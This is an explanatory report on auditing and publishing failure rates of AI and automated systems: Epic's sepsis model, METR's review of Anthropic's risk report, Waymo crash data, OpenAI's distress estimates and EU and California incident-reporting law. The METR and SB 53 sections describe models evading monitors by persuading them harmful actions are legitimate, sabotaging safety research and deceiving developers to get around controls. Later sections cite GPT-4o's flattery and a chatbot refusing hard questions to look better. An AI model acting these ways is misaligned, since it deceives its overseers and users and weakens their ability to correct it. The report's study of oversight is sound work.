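By 2021, hundreds of US hospitals that used Epic Systems' electronic health records had its model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection that doctors need to treat quickly. Epic had developed the model with data from three health systems, and outsiders had published little about how well it worked elsewhere.

In June 2021, Wong, Otles and colleagues at the University of Michigan published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, an audit of a model developed by Epic. The university's hospital was an Epic customer and already had the model's scores and the patients' records, so the team did not need inside access at the company. The audit was therefore independent of Epic but not of the hospital that used the model.

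The researchers used all 38,455 eligible hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019 rather than a sample. They identified sepsis using clinical criteria and diagnosis codes, and found it in 2,552 stays (7%). Then they checked the model's scores from before the sepsis began.

The main measure was the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and random guessing has an AUC of 0.5. Epic had told hospitals that its model's AUC was between 0.76 and 0.83, but in Michigan it was 0.63.

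A hospital also has to choose the score at which the program raises an alert. Epic suggested a score between 5 and 8, and the researchers used 6. The table shows the results at that score.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of sepsis cases. Only 12% of its alerts were correct, so staff would have had to examine about eight patients to find one with sepsis. Doctors had already recognised many of the cases it caught. The model flagged a patient who had not received antibiotics in time in only 183 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis (7%).

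Doctors in Michigan, like the clinicians in Nairobi who saw a green checkmark, had little reason to report a case the program had missed. The researchers could count the 1,709 missed cases because they started with the patients who had sepsis rather than with the alerts.

Epic objected that the researchers had not done the tuning that hospitals should do before using the model. Lowering the alert threshold would have caught more cases but caused more false alarms, and raising it would have done the reverse, but neither would have changed the AUC. Retraining the model on Michigan's patients might have changed it. Some of the gap between the researchers' results and Epic's also came from how the researchers measured performance. When they tested whether the model could predict sepsis within the next 4 to 24 hours, the AUC was between 0.72 and 0.76, much closer to Epic's figures. They also studied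 only one hospital system, so the model may have done better or worse elsewhere.

In October 2022 the health news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model. Epic adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins and made the model rely less on whether a doctor had ordered antibiotics, a sign that the doctor already suspected an infection. It also advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients before using it. The Michigan figures therefore describe the older model. The audit identified a serious weakness, but slowly. It was published 20 months after the last hospital stay in the study, and STAT reported the overhaul 16 months after that.

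### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In October 2026 METR examined an argument about risk rather than a sample of outputs. Anthropic had published a 186-page report in August on the dangers of its models. One section covered misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic had raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low".

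Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports that rating with several claims, including that the company's models were unlikely to be good at doing harm covertly, that severe misalignment it did not know about was very unlikely to be present across a model's behaviour, and that its safeguards would probably stop most of the remaining threats. If one of these claims is weak, the rating depends more on the others.

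Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic engaged them before announcing METR's employee-like access, and it had the right to veto the review or remove any part of it. It removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change any of their conclusions before publication.

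According to 春夏冬, they agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low for Anthropic's models as of 15 July. But they thought this was mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. This matters for later models, because the main reason for the low risk would disappear if they were more capable, whereas good safeguards might still work.

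Jurkovic and colleagues were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have revealed a high risk if there had been one. Anthropic had used a test of covert abilities to judge whether a model could evade the company's internal monitoring. The reviewers considered the test a poor substitute for testing the monitoring itself, because it left out some methods of evasion, such as persuading the monitor that a harmful action was legitimate. Models had since used such methods in real incidents. Some of those incidents also fitted a type of misalignment that Anthropic had argued was unlikely, which cast doubt on its argument.

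The internal version contained evidence withheld from the public, including examples of worrying behaviour by models and of how the monitoring had responded. According to 春夏冬, these examples made the reviewers think the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They also raised the reviewers' estimate of the risk that a model would sabotage safety research in two of the ways Anthropic had considered. The reviewers' overall verdict stayed the same, but their reasons for it changed. Jurkovic and colleagues recommended that Anthropic publish four of the withheld items and have people attack its monitoring from end to end to find gaps.

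METR got much more access for its next assessments, published on 5 November, but could publish less of what it saw. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) leaves out most of the evidence that the assessors had found most informative. Anthropic removed it, saying it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe in general terms what was missing, so readers know that the conclusions rest on evidence they cannot check.

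### The case for confidential audits

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that independent experts should have access to secret evidence from the companies that build the most capable AI systems and should publish their conclusions, much as financial auditors do. Companies have legitimate reasons to keep much of this information secret, since a description of a security system can help an attacker and details of training can help a competitor. Even if a company published everything, few readers could interpret it. Letting companies assess themselves has a poor record in other industries.

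The proposed audits would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the system, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction to AI. Auditors would examine the whole company as well as its products, because a model can do harm before its release and the public can't report what it does inside the company. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot of this sort, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risk of misalignment in AI agents that the companies use internally.

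Audits differ in how far the auditor has to take the company's word. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show this. At AAL-1, which corresponds to the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mostly reach conclusions about a particular system. At AAL-2, they see more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements and assess risks across the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for all developers of frontier systems, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. At AAL-4, the highest level, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company. Neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is yet technically or organisationally possible.

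METR's October review seems closer to AAL-1 than AAL-2, since the reviewers relied on a single document written by Anthropic. They could find weak arguments in it, but not incidents that Anthropic had left out. The employee-like access that began in October looks like a step towards AAL-2.

Staff of METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that assess AI systems helped write the paper, and they have an interest in its proposal because their employers would get more work and influence if auditing became standard. Their point about secret evidence does not depend on their motives, and the October review supports it. The public version of Anthropic's report gave too favourable an impression of the company's monitoring, and METR could point this out because it had read the private version.

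### Objections to auditing

Thorough audits take a lot of work. 春夏冬 describes how SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, reviewed the section on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's February report. SecureBio received the unredacted report and 110 pages of extra material, and Anthropic answered more than 70 follow-up questions over two months. The largest companies can afford this. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in evaluating models and related work. A landlord who screens a few hundred tenants a year cannot pay for even a small audit. But many landlords may use the same screening program, so one audit of its developer could serve them all. Local checks would still be necessary, because a model can do well on its developer's data and much worse elsewhere, as the Epic model did in Michigan.

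Audits also go out of date. METR published its October review 97 days after the date to which Anthropic's conclusion applied. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that a correct finding can become misleading within days or weeks, as companies change their models and the surrounding software. They suggest that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds, and that the finding lapse automatically when those conditions change. They also suggest periodic reviews of slow-moving matters such as a company's safety culture, extra reviews prompted by major releases and serious incidents, and continuous monitoring by software of the things that change fastest.

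A rule requiring a new audit when a deployed system changes would help only if it specified in enough detail which changes count. None of the three changes that made Claude Code worse in the spring of 2026 involved a new model, so a rule that required a new audit only after a model release would not have applied to any of them. A rule that covered every change would have required three audits in six weeks, which is realistic only if software does most of the checking.

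Auditors who depend on the companies they audit may be too lenient. Anthropic wants its evaluators to hold no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. Yet it pays Accenture directly, because the pooled or government funds it would prefer do not yet exist. METR is funded by donations, refuses money from AI companies and their employees, and has a small contract with the European AI Office. But it accepts extensive free use of the companies' models for its research.

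Social ties can influence auditors as well as money. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) cites METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such close ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also thinks that METR has too few people for the job, and objects that any authority it has over Anthropic lasts only as long as Anthropic allows. Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but bank examiners have legal authority.

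METR's published criticisms are some evidence against the charge that it is too friendly. Within six months it found that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared and that one of the company's warning thresholds had plausibly been crossed. But in its May, October and November reviews of the risk reports, METR also agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low or very low. This agreement doesn't settle whether METR is too friendly, because a timid auditor might have written the same thing even if the risk was higher. To reduce such doubts, Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial ties and wait for a period before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also propose new ways of paying auditors, and standard contracts so that a company cannot shop around for a lenient one. None of these measures would let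 an auditor stay on against a company's wishes, which only a law or a binding contract could do.

Finally, an auditor needs a standard to audit against. Vadlamani and colleagues note that regulations set a numerical test for some kinds of discrimination, but people often treat safety as something they will recognise when they see it. Kim and colleagues point out that training and accreditation for AI auditors are also at an early stage. Brundage and colleagues want an accreditation scheme and a body to oversee auditors, modelled on the one that supervises financial auditors in the US.

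Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, doubts that the field is ready for audits of the risk that people lose control of AI. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that companies' claims about this risk are too vague to verify or disprove, and that there are no settled methods for measuring it. Cotra therefore wants outside evaluators to act more like scientists, who form their own hypotheses and collect evidence, than like inspectors with a checklist. Cotra also wants them to publish as much of the evidence as they can. Readers could then judge the evaluators as well as the company, and a company would gain less by choosing a friendly evaluator.

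If an audit's most informative evidence has to stay secret, as in METR's November assessment, outsiders can't judge how well the evaluators interpreted it. Cotra accepts that some secrecy is unavoidable. For example, METR described the methods of its August investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, but did not publish the prompts it had used. A reasonable compromise is to let auditors see the secret material but require them to state which conclusions depend on it, as METR did in November.

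The lack of standards matters much less for many everyday systems. An auditor of the insurer's chatbot can look up the right answer in the policy documents, and the Michigan researchers could use established criteria for sepsis. For such systems, the main obstacles are getting a fair sample of real use and finding someone to pay for reading it.

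## Published metrics: what a figure about failures has to contain

A company that runs an AI system already has the records that an outside auditor has to get access to, so it can count the system's failures and publish the result. But the company also decides what to count and whether to publish it.

Most numbers that developers publish about their models are test scores, such as the share of a fixed set of questions a model answered correctly before release. Test scores help buyers compare models, but a system can do much worse in use than its developer's figures suggest, as Epic's sepsis model did in Michigan. To learn how often a deployed system fails, someone has to count failures among real uses.

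### One chatbot, five failure rates

The insurer's chatbot held 200,000 conversations last quarter and drew 40 complaints. Suppose those conversations contained a million answers to 50,000 customers. The insurer pays people to read a large random sample and estimates from it that the chatbot gave 6,000 wrong answers in 4,000 conversations with 3,000 customers. The insurer also estimates that 400 of those conversations cost the customer money.

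| What the insurer counts | Out of | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 customers who got a wrong answer | 50,000 customers | 6% |
| 4,000 conversations with a wrong answer | 200,000 conversations | 2% |
| 6,000 wrong answers | 1,000,000 answers | 0.6% |
| 400 conversations that cost a customer money | 200,000 conversations | 0.2% |
| 40 complaints | 200,000 conversations | 0.02% |

All five figures are correct, and the highest is 300 times the lowest. An insurer that wanted to look good could announce that 99.98% of conversations drew no complaint. Readers can't interpret any of these percentages unless the insurer also states what it counted as a failure and what total it divided by.

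Readers also need to know what period a failure rate covers, because an average can hide a short period with many more failures. For example, a chatbot with steady traffic might have 4,000 faulty conversations in a quarter, or 2% of the total. If 3,000 of them took place in the two weeks after an update, the chatbot failed in nearly 10% of conversations during those weeks.

How the company finds its cases matters just as much. The 2% comes from people reading a random sample, and the 0.02% from customer complaints. If the insurer switched from counting complaints to reading samples, its published failure rate would rise a hundredfold even if the chatbot stayed the same.

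A customer deciding whether to phone the insurer instead also needs a figure for comparison, such as the share of calls in which the insurer's staff give a wrong answer. The comparison is fair only if the staff and the chatbot get similar questions. If customers save their hardest questions for the phone, the staff will look less accurate than they are.

A figure from a sample should come with a margin of error. If the readers found 20 faulty conversations among 1,000, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 1.2% to 3.1%, so a rise from 2% to 2.5% in the next quarter could easily be due to chance. Somebody outside the company should also be able to check the figure, by repeating the calculation with published data or by reading some of the conversations in confidence.

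### How Waymo compares its cars with human drivers

Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, publishes a figure with nearly all of these parts. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, mostly in and around Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Over the distance Waymo's cars had driven, those rates amount to about 182 crashes for Waymo and about 1,023 for human drivers.

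Waymo takes its crash data from reports that it must file by law with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. A standing NHTSA order requires companies running automated driving systems to report every crash in which someone alleges an injury or an airbag inflates, as well as many with only minor damage. NHTSA publishes the reports and can investigate a company whose reports look inconsistent. Waymo lists the identification number of each report it used, so an outsider can look for crashes that it left out.

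Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, and it counts injuries to anyone involved, including pedestrians and people in other cars. It excludes crashes in which nothing touched its vehicle, because police records of human drivers' crashes also leave out vehicles that nothing touched. If a driver swerves around a Waymo stopped in the road and hits a cyclist, Waymo does not count the crash unless someone also hits the Waymo.

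The unit of counting can also change the result. Most crashes involve more than one vehicle, so in 2022 the US had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Waymo counts its own crashed vehicles, so it compares them with crashed vehicles in the human data. Comparing them with human crashes instead would make Waymo look about 1.7 times as dangerous as it should.

Police records, like other collections of reports, leave out whatever nobody reports. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes never reach the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles (3.77 × 0.68), and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to 74%. The 32% is a national estimate, and Waymo acknowledges that the true share may differ between cities. However, Waymo does not adjust the human rate for crashes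 in which an airbag inflates, and its cars still had 82% fewer of those.

To make the comparison fair, Waymo uses records of passenger vehicles on similar roads in the counties where it operates. It also gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, because crash rates vary by location. Human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. San Francisco accounts for 30% of Waymo's miles but 54% of the crashes expected of human drivers. In the other four areas together, the reduction is about 73%.

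Chance explains little of the reduction. With about 182 crashes, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 79% to 85%, assuming the human crash rate is right. Waymo's best-known figure, 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, is less precise because it depends on only about three crashes. The company does not publish a separate figure for fatal crashes because its cars have not driven far enough for a meaningful comparison.

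The human drivers in the comparison include drunk, tired and distracted ones. The 82% figure therefore supports the claim that Waymo's cars crash less than the drivers now on the road, which is what Waymo set out to measure. It does not show how the cars compare with a sober, attentive driver.

The figure also covers Waymo's whole history of driverless operation, so it responds slowly to recent changes. Waymo had reported 82% fewer injury crashes after about 170 million miles, and it reported the same reduction after 220 million in *From the road* (2026). If its injury crash rate had doubled over the next 51 million miles, the cumulative reduction would have fallen only from 82% to 79%. To judge whether the latest software was safe, a regulator would need a figure for that software alone, which would have a wider margin of error.

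### Cars in closed freeway lanes

Waymo's comparison covers surface streets only, because its cars have driven comparatively few miles on freeways. It also counts only crashes, so a car that speeds through a construction site without hitting anything does not affect the result.

Waymo cars drove into highway construction zones 13 times in April and May 2026. According to the chronology in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed, six cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven more in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked off closed lanes. The software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* reports that one rider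 feared for their life and that Waymo offered three free rides.

Waymo restricted freeway driving the day after the May incidents and recalled 3,871 vehicles in June. Such a recall formally notifies NHTSA of a safety defect and its remedy. Waymo owns the cars, so it can update their software itself. The updated NHTSA filing describes changes that made the cars better at recognising construction zones and slowed them down when they might be in one. Some cars had returned to freeways by 25 June, and all had the new software by 29 June.

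The problem came back in the autumn. Waymo recorded eight incidents involving closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). On 5 November three cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, on another freeway, a Waymo tried to get past highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing the traffic.

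California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars, barred Waymo from all freeways in the state on 11 November. It called Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard" to public safety because its cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The DMV also noted that these incidents had followed the restrictions and corrections made after 18 May, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.

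Members of the public made some of the incidents widely known. Barmann (2026) writes in *Waymos Get Kicked Off California Freeways Again After Viral Incident on I-280* that a passenger had posted a video of a drive through a construction zone in May. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that another driver filmed the encounter with the highway patrol in November. The Associated Press account does not identify who first noticed the three cars near Burlingame.

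Waymo may have known about many of the entries before anybody complained. Its safety committee met the day after the incidents of 19 April and again the day after those of 18 May, and its cars' sensors record what happens around them. These failures were therefore probably not hard to detect. They were missing from the company's best-known safety figure because it does not count failures of this kind.

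Waymo responded to the ban by saying that the entries on Route 101 had caused no injuries or collisions. It suspended freeway rides in its other markets but kept operating on surface streets. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that Waymo also called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". On 19 November it filed two more recalls, each apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One was for the closed lanes, and Waymo is keeping its cars off freeways while it works on a lasting remedy. The other, which followed a collision, was for cars that did not respond properly to police officers directing traffic by hand. Waymo had already finished updating the software for that problem on 6 November, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

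The 82% figure is compatible with the ban but a poor defence against it, because Waymo's cars can crash much less than human drivers on city streets and still be a danger to construction workers on a freeway. Eleven incidents in 40 days could mean a high or a low failure rate, depending on how many closures the cars met. If they met 1,000, they failed at 1.1% of them, and if they met 100,000, at 0.011%. Judging Waymo's claim that the incidents were isolated would require the number of closures, and comparing the cars with human drivers would also require the rate at which humans enter closed lanes.

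A crash rate also leaves out cases in which a car illegally passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone. Tanya Topka, who runs NHTSA's defects office, wrote to Waymo about a letter documenting 19 times its cars had done this in Austin, Texas. In December 2025 Waymo filed a recall for cars that stopped for a bus and then set off again while the bus's lights were still flashing (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). Most of the violations NHTSA is now examining happened after Waymo said it had installed the fix, and in November 2026 the agency opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked.

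### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

Crashes leave damage and police reports, but a conversation that makes someone's mental state worse may leave only a transcript. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, October 2025) estimates the share of ChatGPT users who show signs of crisis in a given week. The last column below applies these estimates to the 800 million weekly users that OpenAI reported that month.

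| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (includes implicit signs) | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

One person can show more than one of these signs, so the rows should not be added together. The denominator again makes a large difference. The share of users with possible signs of psychosis or mania is seven times the share of messages with such signs, because a user counts after one such message but may send many others without them.

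OpenAI worked with mental health clinicians to write detailed descriptions of these signs and of how ChatGPT should respond, then used the descriptions to measure conversations in ordinary traffic. It warned that conversations with these signs are so rare that small differences in method can change the estimates substantially, and that its figures might change as its methods improved.

Suppose 50 in every 100,000 users really show signs of suicidal planning, and a classifier finds all of them but also wrongly flags one in every 1,000 other users. It will flag about 150 people in every 100,000, or 0.15%, and two-thirds of them will be false alarms. Missed cases would instead make the figure too low. To correct for both kinds of error, a reader needs to know how often the classifier makes each one.

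These estimates also do not give a failure rate, because a person can be in crisis and get a good answer. OpenAI said that an update to GPT-5 had cut the rate of responses that fell short of its standards by 65% to 80% in several areas of mental health. But a 70% reduction could mean a fall from 10% of responses to 3%, or from 1% to 0.3%. OpenAI gave absolute scores only for deliberately difficult conversations. In those about suicide and self-harm, the updated model met the standards 91% of the time, up from 77% for the earlier GPT-5.

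OpenAI reported that the clinicians who judged the answers reached the same verdict between 71% and 77% of the time. Disagreement is normal in such judgements, but it means that any measured failure rate depends partly on who does the judging.

Outsiders could not verify the estimates because the conversations were private and OpenAI published neither the measuring software nor a sample for others to classify. Steven Adler, who used to lead product safety work at OpenAI, objected in The New York Times the day after publication that the company had given no figures for earlier months. Without them, readers could not tell whether the problem was growing. The simulated mental health conversations in the GPT-6 Astra system card measure how the model responds, so they don't update the estimate of how many real people are in distress.

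Privacy is a good reason not to publish the conversations, but some checks are still possible. OpenAI could let an independent team classify a random sample in confidence, or release the classifier's error rates. It could also repeat the estimates every quarter with the same method, which would at least show a trend.

### How much developers disclose

OpenAI's estimates were unusual because they described real use at all. In the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, Wan and colleagues found that companies were among their most opaque about real use, training data and computing power. The average score was 40 out of 100, but IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14 each.

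The five companies in the index that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most capable models, scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies disclose enough to avoid an embarrassingly low score but have little reason to lead. IBM's score shows that a company can disclose far more than most do, although IBM sells mainly to businesses and may face different drawbacks from disclosure than a company with hundreds of millions of consumers.

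The index measures whether a company discloses information, so a high score would not mean that a model was safe. A developer that published a high failure rate would score better on that point than one that kept a low rate secret.

### Choosing the figure and chasing it

When publication is voluntary, companies with flattering figures have more reason to publish. Readers who average the published figures will get too favourable a view of the industry. A single company can also give too favourable a view of itself if it measures many things and announces only the best result.

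*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that developers could choose which of their scores to make public on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by asking people to choose between two anonymous answers. Meta privately tested 27 versions on the site before it released its Llama 4 models. If 27 versions were equally good, chance alone would put the highest score about two standard deviations above their true level. The Arena's scores measure preferences rather than failures, but a company that calculated 27 failure rates and published only the lowest would mislead readers in the same way.

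A published figure can also change what a company does. If the insurer promises to reduce complaints, it can correct the chatbot's mistakes or move the complaint form to a page few customers find. Either would improve the figure, but only correcting the mistakes would help customers. OpenAI had a version of this problem when its GPT-4o update did well in an A/B test because its flattery won users' approval.

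Medicine offers stronger evidence, because researchers can follow what happens to patients. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing surgeons' and hospitals' death rates for heart bypass surgery. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) compared these states with others and found that surgeons and hospitals had shifted the operation towards healthier patients, who were less likely to die. Sicker patients had worse results, and costs rose. The states adjusted the death rates for patients' condition, but doctors knew things about their patients that the adjustment missed.

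A developer could also improve its failure rate by avoiding hard cases. The insurer's chatbot, for example, could refuse every complicated question. That might be right if a member of staff answered instead, but customers would be worse off if nobody did. Publishing the share of refused questions beside the failure rate would reveal the change. Waymo's adjustment for location serves a similar purpose, because comparing its cars with people who drive in the same neighbourhoods reduces what the company gains from choosing easy ones. Taking the cars off freeways will reduce closed-lane incidents to zero, which protects construction workers now but does not show that the software has improved.

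### What others can do with a published figure

Despite these problems, outsiders can test a published figure. Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US body funded by insurers, examined 736 crashes of self-driving vehicles on public roads. They judged that a human driver would have had to report only 22% of them to the police. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, they could calculate crash rates only for Waymo, because no mileage was available for the other companies. Those companies also had to report their crashes, but without mileage nobody could tell whether their cars were safer than Waymo's.

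The IIHS work also shows that outsiders can check a company's figures without accepting its definitions. Waymo's downloadable files contain the miles driven in each area and the crashes in each category, so a critic can drop the correction for unreported human crashes, leave out San Francisco, or count crashes with airbag deployments instead of crashes with injuries. Each of these changes alters the results, but they still favour Waymo. The critic has to rely on Waymo for the mileage, so the mileage is a good subject for an audit.

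OpenAI's estimates were also useful, even though nobody outside the company could verify them. Mengesha and colleagues needed them to try to work out whether chatbots were becoming safer per conversation, which the incident databases could not show. The estimates were rough, but their definition was known, so the researchers could use them as a starting point to adjust and criticise.

Buyers can use published figures in negotiations. A hospital choosing between two AI scribes could ask each supplier for the share of notes with a medication error, measured the same way, and treat a refusal as a reason for caution. Rivals have an interest in challenging a competitor's flattering figure and may have the expertise to do it. These pressures are weak if every company uses a different definition or none publishes anything.

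A company that reports the same figure at regular intervals also finds it harder to be selective. It has to choose the definition before it knows the later results, and readers can see if it drops the figure or changes the method after a bad quarter.

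## What laws require of reporting, auditing and publication

Companies are often legally free to publish no failure figures and invite no auditors. A law can require them to report failures to an authority, pay for an audit or publish figures, and can give the public somewhere to complain. Most laws written for AI are too new for anyone to know how well they work, but similar duties for medical devices and aircraft are decades old.

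### High-risk systems in the European Union

The EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, has its most detailed rules for "high-risk" systems. Such systems include programs that rank job applicants or score people for credit, and AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices. The insurer's chatbot is probably not high-risk, because it explains policies and does not decide who gets cover or at what price.

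*Article 72* of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system (the company that puts it on the market, usually the developer) to have a written monitoring plan and to actively collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use. The data can come from deployers or other sources, which could include user reports. The article does not specify how many outputs anyone has to check, and it does not require a failure rate.

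The Commission has to issue a template for these plans by 2 September 2027. Regulators will be able to work out failure rates if the template requires providers to report how many uses there were, how many they checked and how many had failed, but not if it requires only a description of procedures.

The provider must also report any "serious incident", but not near misses, to the authority that supervises such products in the country where the incident happened. Sidhu and colleagues quote the definition, which covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment.

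The European Commission's *Article 73* requires the provider of an AI system to report an incident as soon as it finds that the system caused or probably caused it, and at most 15 days after the provider, or in some cases the deployer, becomes aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement of the law. The provider can send an incomplete report first. It must investigate, and it must tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that could hide the cause. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures. The article does not require anyone to tell the public.

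These deadlines limit how long a company can wait to report a failure it knows about, but not how long a failure can go unnoticed. Epic's sepsis model gave no alert in 1,709 cases in Michigan. If hospital staff treat such a case as ordinary sepsis, nobody becomes aware of an incident and the 15-day period never starts. In the earlier formula for the number of reports, a reporting duty can raise r, the chance that someone reports a failure they have noticed, but it has little effect on v, the chance that anyone notices the failure. The monitoring duty can raise v. Without it, a provider could reduce the number of failures it has to report by looking for them as little as possible.

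For AI medical devices, Article 73 of the AI Act requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights, because medical device rules already require manufacturers to report deaths and injuries. The same exception applies to some other high-risk systems whose providers have equivalent duties. This spares companies from reporting the same event twice, but anyone who wants to count AI failures will have to combine the records of several regulators.

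### When the European duties begin

In *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), the European Commission expected the rules for reporting serious incidents to apply from August 2026. The EU then postponed most of the requirements for high-risk AI, partly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, applies these requirements from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

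The monitoring and reporting duties in Articles 72 and 73 should in practice also start on the new dates, although the amendment does not list those articles among the postponed provisions. Both articles concern only high-risk systems, and the EU postponed the rules that define those systems.

The Act will apply to systems already on the market before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly after it. A company that started selling a CV-ranking program in November 2027 and never significantly redesigned it could still not have to report incidents involving the program years later. This exception also gives providers a reason to describe their updates as minor. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

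### The most capable models

Other parts of the Act already apply. Providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, which the Act describes as having "systemic risk", have had duties since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. These providers must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

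A voluntary code of practice, which most of the relevant providers have signed, gives more precise deadlines. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), a company that has signed must send its first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. It must then send updates every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. It must also look for incidents in the news, research papers and incident databases, and give users and other outsiders a clear way to report them. Five of the 11 developers whose safety frameworks Sidhu and colleagues examined mentioned no reporting channel.

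The Commission's template for these reports includes the date the incident began and the date the provider detected it. The AI Office could use the two dates to calculate detection delays, which companies seldom disclose. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the template does not define an incident's "end date", which could mean the day the provider fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. They also note that its questions about who suffered harm focus on users, so it could miss affected persons such as a patient whose doctor used the system.

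California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable ("frontier") models, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Sidhu and colleagues list four kinds:

- someone gains access to a model's trained parameters, or changes or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and does harm
- the developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury
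- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

Under the law, a catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident. If the incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents, and from 2027 the office must publish a yearly summary of the reports with names removed.

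The item about deception is unusual because it applies even if nobody was harmed. Under the EU's definition, a model disabling its developer's monitoring would be a serious incident only if some harm followed. In California, the developer would have to report it if it increased catastrophic risk enough, although the developer initially makes that judgement.

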